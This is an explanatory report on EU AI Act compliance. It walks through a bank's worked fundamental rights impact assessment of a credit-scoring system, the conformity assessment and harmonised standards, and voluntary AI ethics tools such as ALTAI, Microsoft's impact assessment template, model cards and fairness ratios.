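The bank in this example buys a newly launched scoring system and plans to start using it in March 2028, so it can't rely on the exemption for older systems. Before it writes the FRIA, it tests the system on last year's 40,000 applications. The system approves 60% of the 30,000 applicants in group A and 45% of the 10,000 in group B, the same invented figures as before.

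For element (a), the bank explains that the system scores every application for a consumer loan and that the score determines whether the application clears a cut-off and succeeds, unless a loan officer intervenes. The bank also records what it won't use the scores for. If the vendor designed the system for loan decisions, using it to choose which customers receive advertising would fall outside the intended purpose.

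Element (b) is short. The bank intends to use the system for two years, every day, for about 110 applications a day.

For element (c), the bank lists applicants and the people who apply jointly with them or guarantee their loans. It then looks for groups among the applicants that the system may treat differently. In the test, 7,000 applicants have only a short local borrowing record, many because they moved to the country recently. Applicants with short records make up 40% of group B (4,000 people) but only 10% of group A (3,000 people).

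**Non-discrimination.** For element (d), the bank starts with the gap in approval rates, which amounts to 1,500 loans a year for group B. It then compares applicants with similar incomes, debts and histories of missed payments to see how much of the gap reflects differences that matter to a lender. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5, which is about 500 people a year.

The bank traces most of these 500 refusals to the weight the system gives to a long local borrowing record. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still be indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. After accounting for income, the bank finds little evidence that people with short records default more often. It rates the probability of harm as high. Exposure is medium, because the rule affects 4,000 of the 10,000 people in group B. Gravity is high, and effort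 is medium because most refused applicants can try another lender.

The bank needs a matrix to combine the ratings, and this example uses a simple one. If two levels are the same or adjacent, the result is the higher level. If they are further apart, the result is one level below the higher. Mantelero's matrices may give different results in some cells.

The bank then considers two measures. The first is for a loan officer to review every refusal of an applicant with a short record, whichever group the person belongs to. The officer can accept proof of regular rent payments in place of a longer record. A second test, in which officers decide a sample of past cases again, suggests that this would cut the unexplained gap from 5 percentage points to 1, or from about 500 people to 100. The second measure is a quick appeal, in which every refused applicant receives the main reasons for the refusal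 and can get a fresh decision from a different officer within five working days.

| Non-discrimination | No measures | Manual review | Manual review and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Exposure | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Likelihood** | **High** | **Medium** | **Medium** |
| Gravity | High | High | High |
| Effort | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Severity** | **High** | **High** | **Medium** |
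| **Overall impact** | **High** | **High** | **Medium** |

Manual review gets about 400 more people their loans, but the overall rating stays at "high". The levels are broad, so a measure can do a lot of good without changing a right's rating. A bank that looked only at the final rating might drop the review as useless, so banks should record the number of people affected beside each rating.

The bank first rates the risk to data protection as medium. The system already uses income, debts and borrowing records, and all 40,000 applicants are exposed, but the harm is unlikely, would usually be minor and is easy to put right.

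Manual review raises the overall rating to high. Loan officers would like to see full bank statements from the 7,000 people with short records. These statements show payments to doctors, churches and lawyers, so an officer is quite likely to see private information that is irrelevant to the loan, and it may influence the officer's decision. Probability and gravity are now high, while exposure and effort are medium. This intrusion would also affect Group B more, because far more of its members have short records.

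The bank responds by accepting only a payslip and proof of rent. Probability and gravity both fall to low, while exposure and effort stay at medium. The overall rating returns to medium.

Without the appeal, manual review clearly helps group B, but it leaves the rating for non-discrimination at high and raises that for data protection from medium to high. This would have been hard to see if the bank had averaged the two ratings. Because the ratings are separate, the bank can see which right its remedy has damaged and fix the remedy. A complete FRIA would assess consumer protection in the same way, including the risk that the system approves loans people can't repay.

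Manual review also belongs under element (e), human oversight. The system would refuse about 4,000 of the 7,000 people with short records. At 20 minutes each, reviewing these refusals would take roughly 1,300 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job. The bank should state in the FRIA who will do this work, what training they will have and that they may approve a loan against the score. The reviews will not happen unless the bank budgets for the post.

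For element (f), the bank decides when the risk counts as having materialised. It will compare the groups every month. If the unexplained gap exceeds 3 points for two months in a row, the head of lending must suspend the system, return to manual decisions and reopen the refusals from that period. The appeal serves as the complaint mechanism. None of these thresholds comes from the Act, but without them the bank could write little more than that it will monitor the situation.

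### How far the ratings depend on who makes them

Another team might have rated the same bank differently. For example, the bank rated exposure as medium because the rule on borrowing records affects 4,000 people in group B. The team could also have rated it very high, because the system scores everyone in group B. Under the bank's matrix, the overall rating would then be very high before any measures and still high after both. Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them decides whether the bank tells the authority that a medium or a high risk remains.

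This problem affects more than one method. Ferrigno and colleagues draw on sociological research to argue that people see the same AI risk differently, and that harms to values such as dignity and autonomy are hard to measure. The bank's managers might sincerely regard a refused loan as a nuisance, but a family that needed the loan to buy a car for getting to work would not.

A matrix without numbers can still involve arithmetic. The bank's matrix gives the same results as numbering the levels from one to four, averaging each pair and rounding up. Mantelero's objection to averaging is stronger when applied across different rights than within a single right. Within a single right, probability and exposure describe the same harm, so an assessor has to combine them somehow. But privacy and equal treatment are different entitlements, and a gain in one doesn't make up for a loss in the other.

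The method makes the judgements visible, which is the best reply to the charge that it is subjective. A supervisor who reads "exposure: medium, because 4,000 of 10,000 have short records" can see what the bank did and disagree with it, which would be much harder if the bank had only written that it takes discrimination seriously. Mantelero also relies on experts to make the ratings, and the Catalan authority wants several kinds of expert on the team. This should help, although FRA's findings suggest that such people are scarce, and a bank that picks its own experts may pick people who are likely to agree with it.

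The AI Office could test agreement between teams by having two in the same company complete the draft template separately during its trials, then comparing the results. If the results often differed by a level or more, the final template would need definitions with examples, such as what share of a group counts as medium exposure.

Ferrigno and colleagues propose a different approach based on legal reasoning. The assessor works through "what-if" scenarios, from the general use of a system down to particular situations, and identifies the obligations and rights affected in each. Where rights conflict, the assessor weighs them by proportionality, which is roughly whether the benefit to one justifies the harm to the other. New facts can overturn the conclusion. This approach suits the bank's dilemma over bank statements, because the bank had to decide how much privacy it could ask people to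 give up for a fairer decision. But it involves at least as much judgement as the four levels do, and would be harder for a company without lawyers. An assessor can also combine the two approaches, using the ratings to see that the remedy has created a conflict and the proportionality analysis to help resolve it.

### Whether affected people should have a say

The bank completed all six elements without speaking to any applicants, which Article 27 allows. The Parliament's 2023 position would have required larger deployers to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible, and to give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. The negotiators dropped both requirements. (Ferrigno and colleagues describe the six-week period as part of the Act, but it isn't in the final text.) Only the non-binding recital 96 still covers such consultation. Under it,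 deployers "could" involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article for its minimal procedural safeguards and lack of binding rules on participation. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the FRIA to a checklist and describes it as a way to structure discussion of adverse impacts. That discussion is likely to be limited if everyone taking part works for the organisation using the AI system, such as a bank.

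There is a case for leaving the matter to experts rather than consulting the people affected. Few applicants know how a credit model works, and next year's applicants don't yet know that they will apply. Consultation takes time, and a company can easily hold one meeting and use it to justify what it had already decided. A more principled argument draws on Mantelero's (2026) distinction between whether a system fits the values of the communities around it and whether it respects individuals' rights. Discrimination against group B would be wrong even if everyone the bank consulted said they didn't mind.

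That argument works for the question of which rights people have, but less well for the facts behind the ratings, which the people affected often know best. The bank rated effort as medium because it assumed that refused applicants could try another lender. A debt advice centre might tell it that other local lenders use the same scoring system and that many refused applicants end up borrowing at very high interest. Effort would then start at high, and the quick appeal might lower it only to medium. Severity would stay high even after both measures, and so would the overall rating that the bank sends to its supervisor.

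The GDPR goes slightly further than Article 27 on consultation. A company carrying out a DPIA must seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". The Catalan joint template has a heading for this in the DPIA part. A bank that consults people properly could ask about refusals and appeals in the same interviews as it asks about data, and use the answers in both assessments.

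Having to hold a six-week consultation for every system would be a heavy burden for a small lender. It would take only a few days to speak to at least one organisation that represents the affected people, and to record what it said and what the company changed as a result. The Commission can't impose this duty through a template, because Article 27 doesn't require it, but it could include a question about whom the deployer consulted. That might prompt a bank that had consulted nobody to speak to someone before answering.

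## What does conformity assessment check, and when does it fall on the user of a system?

The bank can't complete its FRIA without information from the vendor of its credit-scoring system. The vendor produces most of that information for the conformity assessment, in which it must show that the system meets Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. For credit scoring and recruitment, the vendor does this assessment itself and needs no outside approval before selling the system. A bank or retailer that alters a system or gives it a new purpose may have to do the assessment in the vendor's place.

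### What the provider must show

Article 9, on risk management, governs how the provider applies the other requirements. In Osborne Clarke's amended text, those are roughly as follows:

- **Data (Article 10):** the training and test data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider has examined them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.
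- **Technical documentation (Article 11):** an up-to-date file allows an authority to judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
- **Logs (Article 12):** the system automatically records events, so that people can trace how it has worked.
- **Instructions (Article 13):** deployers learn the system's purpose, expected accuracy and known risks and, "when appropriate", how it performs for specific groups.
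- **Human oversight (Article 14):** the people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay alert to the habit of trusting it too readily, overrule it and stop it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15):** the system reaches an appropriate level of each and keeps to it throughout its life.

Article 17 covers the company as well as the product. It requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including design control, data management, incident reporting and managers' responsibilities.

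Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave much open to interpretation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, providers are meant to use risk management to work out what such words require of their own product, such as what level of human oversight is "effective". A weak risk assessment can therefore lower the standard a provider applies to every other requirement.

### How a provider manages risk under Article 9

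The provider must run the risk management process throughout the system's life and update it regularly. The process has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when deployers use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that emerge from data on systems already in use.
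4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, if necessary, training. The residual risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must also test the system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance.

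For example, the bank's vendor might identify a risk to people with short local borrowing records and, in tests on past applications, find an unexplained gap of 5 percentage points between groups A and B. It would also consider misuse, such as a bank using scores designed for consumer loans to decide on mortgages. After launch, it would investigate if a customer reported that approvals for group B had suddenly dropped.

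For the fourth step, the vendor could retrain the model to count regular rent payments as evidence of reliability. It could also have the system flag every applicant with a short record for human review, and warn buyers that the score is less reliable for these applicants. Suppose the retraining cuts the unexplained gap to 1.5 points. A bank with 10,000 applicants a year from group B would still refuse about 150 of them for no good reason, and twenty such banks would refuse about 3,000.

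Whether the vendor may sell the system depends partly on a threshold that the vendor sets itself, because the Act doesn't specify one. With a limit of 2 points, only the retrained version passes, but with a limit of 6 points, the original does too. A vendor with a generous limit would still have to reduce the gap as far as is technically feasible, but it also makes the first judgement about what is feasible. So the system in which the bank found a 5-point gap while preparing its FRIA could already have passed its conformity assessment.

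In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters then classified. Only 27 directly address a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data or excessive trust in a system's output. Another 40, including all 18 in Article 9, concern processes, and 20 concern documents. The raters were AI engineers and researchers from a single institution, and they agreed least about which requirements address AI-specific risks, so 27 is an approximate figure. The result for Article 9 is easier to confirm from its text, which requires providers to look for risks but leaves them to work out which technical failures to look for.

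### Internal control or an outside body

Article 43 determines who checks the system. Under internal control, the procedure in Annex VI, the provider does it alone, in three steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the arrangements for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

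In the second step, the provider reviews documents. Annex VI doesn't require a new test of the system, so the review can be no more reliable than the tests the provider ran earlier. If the provider is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. It must keep the documents for ten years and show them to an authority on request.

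The other procedure, in Annex VII, involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The provider submits its quality management system and technical documentation to the notified body, which examines both, with access to the training and test data where it needs them. The notified body can demand more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate and then periodically audits the quality management system.

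| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body (for police, immigration and asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority) |
| The other seven headings of Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment | The provider |
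| Products under most of the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law specifies |

So most systems on the Annex III list, including the bank's and the retailer's, need no outside check. If a system falls under both Annex III and one of those product safety laws, the 2026 amendments give priority to the product law's procedure.

The obvious weakness of internal control is that a company decides whether a product it wants to sell passes. The same team could set the 6-point limit, run the test and sign the declaration. The best argument for internal control is that the provider knows the system and outside assessors with the right skills may be scarce. The Commission can later move any of the seven headings to the notified-body procedure, but it must take into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have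 the capacity.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it, or gives a system that wasn't high-risk a high-risk purpose. A company that builds a system for its own use is a provider from the start.

If the bank puts its own name on the vendor's scoring system, it becomes the provider even if it hasn't changed any code. The article allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, so the vendor could still carry out the assessment. It is less clear whether a market surveillance authority would have to respect such a contract if the vendor failed to do so.

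A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The bank can move the cut-off score within a range the vendor has planned for and documented. It can also have loan officers review refusals, as it did in its FRIA, because this changes the bank's procedure, not the system. But if its data scientists reduce the weight the model gives to a long borrowing record, they alter the model's accuracy and bias, and the bank probably becomes the provider.

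This gives a bank with good engineers a legal reason to choose the weaker remedy. Changing the model would deal with the discrimination at its source, while manual review corrects only some of the results. The bank can avoid the problem by asking the vendor to make the change or to include such adjustments in the initial assessment.

The retailer is more likely to become a provider by accident. Suppose it pays for a general-purpose chatbot that staff use to write emails. The personnel department then connects the chatbot to the applications inbox and tells it to score every CV from 1 to 10 and list the best twenty. This new use makes the chatbot a high-risk system, because it now ranks job applicants, and makes the retailer its provider.

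Before using the tool, the retailer would need a risk management process, technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment by internal control. It would also have a deployer's duties. Article 10 would be especially difficult, because the retailer would have to answer for the quality of training data it has never seen. It is less clear that a recruiter who pastes ten CVs into the chatbot one afternoon has changed the system's intended purpose. The retailer would be unwise to rely on that doubt if the whole department did the same every week.

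The rule on new purposes covers only systems that weren't already high-risk. If the bank uses its consumer-loan score for mortgages without altering the software, it becomes the provider only if a change of use alone counts as a substantial modification. The definition is unclear on whether it does. The bank would be in breach either way, because a deployer must follow the instructions for use.

If the bank builds its own model, or pays a contractor to build one and puts it into service under its own name, it must complete both the conformity assessment and the FRIA. Under Article 17, financial institutions can meet most of the quality management duty by complying with EU rules on their internal governance, but they still need the AI Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring after launch and serious incidents. A retailer that builds its own ranking tool doesn't have this option, but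 it may scale its quality management to its size.

### What the original provider owes the new one

When a deployer takes over as provider, the original provider ceases to be the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate closely with the new one. The 2026 amendments, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, make this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must:

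- supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance;
- disclose known limitations and ways in which the system fails;
- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original provider owes none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The chatbot's maker could do so with one sentence in its terms of use. A retailer that ignored that sentence would have all the duties of a provider but no right under this provision to the information it needs to fulfil them. In practice, the retailer would find it almost impossible to use the chatbot lawfully to rank applicants.

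The exception is defensible, because the maker of a general tool can't prepare documentation for every use that customers might invent. But another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of the AI systems and models it uses. The agreement must cover the information and access the provider needs, and the paragraph makes no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses. The retailer could argue that this requirement covers the chatbot's maker. That argument would probably fail, because it would leave the exception with very little effect. The retailer should read the terms of use before anyone builds such a tool.

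### The state of the harmonised standards

In most EU product law, technical standards turn general requirements into concrete methods, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes the same role for them under the AI Act. Providers don't have to follow harmonised standards, but if a provider follows one that the EU's Official Journal has cited, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, the provider has to find its own way to show, for instance, that its data is "sufficiently representative".

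In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) described the standards' status in July 2026. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, and the digital regulation database Digital Policy Alert record later steps for two of the standards.

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded step |
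|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German consultation on the draft closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Consultation due to close on 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Consultation due to close on 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; data quality and governance | Consultations expected in September 2026 |

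The finished standard, EN 18286, helps only with Article 17. A vendor that follows it can expect its quality management system to be presumed to comply with that article. The legal basis is slightly unclear, because the main provision on the presumption, Article 40(1), mentions the section of the Act that contains Articles 8 to 15 but not the one that contains Article 17. But under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must request standards that support a presumption for both sections, so legislators evidently wanted it to cover Article 17 too.

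The missing standards matter most to companies that sell biometric systems, since they must use a notified body until they can apply standards for Articles 9 to 15. The delay leaves the bank's vendor with less guidance, but the vendor follows the internal control procedure either way.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up delayed standards by letting them skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation then can't change the standard until its next version. If the risk management standard skips the vote, objections to how it treats fundamental rights may not affect the version that companies first use.

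Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about how the Commission ensures that the standards bodies work openly and inclusively (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In late November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

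### Why the existing ISO standards were not enough

The European Commission prefers to use existing international standards where it can. Its *General FAQ* explains that it didn't do so for quality management because ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation, has goals and definitions that don't match the system Article 17 requires.

ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, has a similar mismatch with the AI Act. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice usually means the organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines risk in terms of harm. If a vendor's ranking tool screens out disabled applicants, the harm to them is serious, but the vendor might rate the risk to its own business as low because few rejected applicants ever find out why they were rejected.

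The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It is expressly not for managing risks that organisations face themselves. Some of its vocabulary comes from standards for medical devices, and ISO 31000 appears in an annex for information only.

### Does product-safety logic fit fundamental rights?

CE marking and conformity assessment come from product safety law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the AI Act, unlike other product safety laws, also aims to prevent adverse effects on fundamental rights. The draft standard also rests on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management". Critics argue that a method designed for machines and toys doesn't suit rights, and two limits in Article 9 support their argument.

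Under Article 9(3), the provider has to consider only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If most lenders in a region buy the same credit-scoring system, someone it wrongly refuses at one bank will be refused at nearly all of them. A redesign or a warning from the provider can do little about how many banks use the system, so Article 9 doesn't clearly cover this risk, although it may be among the worst for the applicant.

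The defence is that a provider should answer for what it controls and deployers should deal with the rest. This works reasonably well for the bank, whose FRIA has to consider how its own use of the system may harm applicants, but badly for the private retailer, which doesn't have to carry out a FRIA. If many employers buy the same ranking tool, a wrongly rejected applicant faces the same problem, but neither the vendor nor the retailer has to examine that risk, apart from whatever a data protection assessment picks up.

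The second limit is acceptable residual risk. A manufacturer may reasonably sell ladders if one in a million breaks, because nobody can make an unbreakable ladder and people still need ladders. But each of the 150 people in group B whom the retrained system refuses for no good reason has a right not to suffer discrimination, and a low rate of such refusals doesn't justify them.

Supporters of Article 9 can reasonably reply that loan officers make unfair decisions too, and that a rule allowing no residual risk would ban even a system that was much fairer than the people it replaced. Most rights in the EU Charter also allow proportionate limits, so a provider could read "acceptable" as "justifiable in law" rather than "rare enough". The draft standard has an annex on setting criteria for when interference with fundamental rights is acceptable, but the annex is informative, meaning it gives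 guidance without adding requirements.

Discrimination remains unlawful even when a system has a CE marking. A rejected applicant can sue under discrimination law, and Article 82 of the Act lets an authority demand changes to a system that meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights.

The reply is convincing about the idea of residual risk, but it doesn't settle who should decide what is acceptable. The draft standard requires the provider to set objective criteria but specifies no acceptable levels. For credit scoring, the provider also checks the result. A ladder maker sets limits too, but broken ladders lead to injuries, insurance claims and accident statistics that reveal a bad limit. Wrongly refused loans leave much less evidence, because applicants rarely know what happened to anyone else.

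Legislators foresaw part of this problem. If the standards don't adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission may write its own "common specifications", provided that no suitable standard has been cited in the Official Journal or is expected to be within a reasonable time. These specifications could include the limits missing from the draft, but a single figure for all lenders would be crude, and the Commission would have to defend it.

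People who think the Act already demands too much would resist more detailed rules on rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and the 2026 amendments as largely cosmetic. More detailed rules would add to those demands, but not necessarily to every company's costs, because a small vendor might find it cheaper to meet a published limit on unexplained gaps than to work out its own and defend it to an authority.

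## What do companies use to evaluate the ethics of their AI?

The AI Act leaves both the bank and its vendor to judge what is fair and how much harm is too much. Companies had voluntary methods for this before the Act existed. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted 938 tools in the OECD's catalogue as of July 2025. Some are software. Others are worksheets or decks of cards, which Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) describe in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*.

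Companies mostly use five kinds of tools: questionnaires, company impact assessments, documentation and fairness software, ethics audits, and management standards. With nearly all of them, the company that wants to use or sell the system also decides what to do about the result.

### ALTAI and other questionnaires

Questionnaires are among the most common tools in industry, according to *Ethical AI Governance*, a review of evaluation methods by McCormack and Bendechache (2024). The best-known European one is ALTAI, which the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2020. According to the group's introduction, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, ALTAI covers systems that an organisation develops, deploys, procures or uses, so both buyers and developers can complete it.

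The questions follow the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, with 19 on human agency and oversight alone, by the count in *Human Agency and Oversight*. Before starting, a company should carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment". This is an older and looser use of the term than the one in Article 27 of the Act, and the group offers only sample questions for it. In the expert group's *Fundamental Rights*, they include:

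- Could the system discriminate against people on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age?
- Does the company have processes to test and monitor for discrimination during development, deployment and use?
- Does it have processes to correct any discrimination it finds?
- Could the system limit someone's freedom to express an opinion, join a peaceful demonstration or join a union?

Suppose the retailer's personnel manager answers these questions about the tool that ranks job applicants, with help from the data protection officer and the vendor. She can answer yes to the second question because the vendor tests for bias once a year. But that question is about the process, not the results, so she could give the same answer whether or not the tool ranks women lower. A reader would learn little from her answer unless she attached the test results.

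The web version of ALTAI ends with a chart of how well the company thinks it meets each requirement and recommendations triggered by particular answers. The company decides what to do with them. In *How to complete ALTAI*, the group declines to guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

After the 2019 pilot, the group shortened the list and separated legal obligations from recommendations. Its mandate ended in 2020, so the questions predate the Act and the group no longer maintains them, but people still use them. In *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, Bayerl (2026) reports on a project in which practitioners developed twelve ethics principles for six European uses of AI. Most of the principles matched ALTAI well, although the emphasis varied between uses. ALTAI's topics seem less dated than its legal background.

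In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues recommend ALTAI as the core of an ethics assessment but think it should be used with other tools. They base this on their own work with AI teams, not a controlled test, but it fits the retailer's problem, because a questionnaire can remind people to look for something but they need another method to find it.

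### Microsoft's impact assessment

Some large companies have written their own assessments. Microsoft's is unusually easy to study because the company published the whole form, the Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page still offers the template to other organisations.

Under the 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook, a product team completes the assessment early, typically while it is still defining what the product should be. The work has five parts:

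1. The team describes the system and each intended use, including who will use it, for what task and where.
2. For each use, it lists the people affected and the possible benefits and harms to them. It also picks out the demographic groups that need attention and chooses from fixed descriptions of how complex the task is and what role humans play.
3. It describes the system's limitations, predictable failures, possible misuse and any uses that people should avoid.
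4. It sets out what data the system needs and whether existing data is suitable.
5. It gathers all the harms in one table and proposes a way to deal with each, drawing where possible on the 17 goals in the Standard.

If the bank borrowed this form for its credit-scoring system, it would list applicants, guarantors and loan officers in the second part. It would then choose from five descriptions of the role of humans. The best match is that the system goes ahead unless a reviewer intervenes, because a loan officer can overrule a refusal but doesn't have to look at every one. Choosing that description should prompt the bank to ask how often anyone intervenes.

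The bank would then check three triggers for what Microsoft calls a "Sensitive Use": consequences for someone's legal position or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. Access to credit falls under the first. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a company team with a sensitive use must notify a central body, the Office of Responsible AI, and take further steps.

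For other systems, reviewers who work closer to the product sign the form and confirm that people with different kinds of expertise worked on it. The team must update the form at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

The form is thorough about who might suffer harm, but the team doesn't rate how likely or serious each harm is. Mantelero's method for FRIAs includes both ratings. Without them, a wrongly refused mortgage and a confusing error message can end up in the same table with nothing to show which matters more.

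#### The 2026 rules for using other companies' AI

The form is still the 2022 version, but Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard behind it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes separate chapters in the Standard for developing AI and for deploying other companies' applications. The deployment chapter is new and covers a position much like the bank's.

A Microsoft team that wants to use an outside application first checks the developer's documentation for intended uses, limitations and ways people might misuse the product. It can't proceed with uses that company policy restricts, and sensitive uses go to review. The team then evaluates the risks of its own deployment, including their likelihood and impact where appropriate, and records the residual risk and its reasons for proceeding. After launch, it monitors the application and shares what it learns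 with the developer.

Microsoft reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses in the year to June 2026, and nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. The review process is clearly in active use, but these counts don't show how many products changed as a result. Microsoft describes one review, of an AI agent named Copilot Cowork that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers. The released agent refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. This is a sensible limit, but it's hard to tell from outside whether it came from the review or the designers had already planned it.

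#### A score that can hide a weak point

Another form, the *RAI Assessment Template*, comes from a Microsoft project on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The assessor scores five things from one to five: how clearly the team set the scope, how well it identified risks, how adequate the controls are, how good the evidence is, and how well the team has organised future work. A total of 20 or more out of 25 means "Approved".

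A team could score five points in every category except controls, score one point there, and still pass with 21. Its system would be very well documented but have almost no safeguards against the harms the documents describe. The template includes a warning that the assessment can't certify a system's safety or fairness, but a busy manager is more likely to remember the word "Approved". A company that uses the form should set a minimum for each of the five scores as well as for the total.

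### Model cards and fairness software

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. The developer describes what the model is for, which uses to avoid, what data went into training and testing, and how well the model performs, preferably with separate results for different groups of people.

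The breakdown of accuracy by group matters a good deal. Suppose the bank's vendor reports that its system correctly predicted repayment for 90% of applicants in a test. That figure could combine 92% accuracy for 33,000 people with long borrowing records and 80% for 7,000 with short ones. The bank couldn't see from the overall figure that the error rate for the second group was more than twice that for the first.

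Companies still widely use model cards. Microsoft revised its template over the past year, partly because of new transparency rules in California and the EU, and since January 2026 it has also published 20 cards for applications and platform services. An application card is often more useful to a buyer such as a bank, which is buying a finished scoring product and not just the model inside it. The developer normally decides how much to disclose in both kinds of card.

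Fairness software can check some of those figures. IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free package, in 2018 and handed it to the Linux Foundation in 2020. It is still available, though new releases have been infrequent. Microsoft still recommends Fairlearn, a similar package that began at the company.

A data scientist loads a table with one row per person, showing the person's group, the system's decision and, if known, what happened afterwards. The software then calculates how differently the system treats the groups. Somebody still has to choose the groups, the measure of fairness and how large a gap counts as a problem.

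#### The bank's approval ratio

The bank can do the simplest of these calculations without any software. In its test, the system approved 45% of applicants in group B and 60% in group A:

**Approval ratio = 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75**

This number is called "disparate impact" in AI Fairness 360. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. A rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule sets the warning threshold at 0.8. US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 for employment decisions such as hiring and promotion, and generally treated a lower ratio as evidence of an adverse effect on the group.

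The bank falls below the 0.8 threshold. To reach it, the system would have to approve 48% of group B, which is 300 more people a year than it approves now. Equal approval rates would require 1,500 more than now, so a bank that aimed only for 0.8 could stop after a fifth of that increase.

The four-fifths rule isn't a legal test in the EU, where discrimination law sets no fixed ratio above which a lender is safe. A bank might be able to justify a lending rule that produces a ratio of 0.75 but not one that produces a ratio of 0.85.

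With 40,000 applications, a ratio of 0.75 shows a real difference between the two groups' approval rates, because the gap is far too large to be chance. A lender with only 20 applicants from group B would have to be more careful. If it approved nine of them and 60% of group A, its ratio would also be 0.75, but one more approval in group B would raise it to 0.83.

The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. In its FRIA, the bank traced 10 of the 15 percentage points to income, debts and missed payments, so the raw ratio overstates the problem. If the system treated group B as it treats similar people in group A, it would approve about 50% of them instead of 45%. That gives an adjusted ratio of 0.9, which looks harmless under the four-fifths rule because it is above 0.8, but the remaining gap still means about 500 unexplained refusals a year.

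The bank must also choose carefully what it adjusts for. Most of those 500 refusals occur because the system favors people with a long local borrowing record. If the bank compared only people with equally long records, most of the remaining gap would disappear, along with the evidence of the rule it needs to justify.

A further complication is that the same gap gives very different ratios depending on how generous the lender is:

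| Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Ratio of approvals (B to A) | Ratio of refusals (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.84 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 45% | 15 points | 0.75 | 1.4 |
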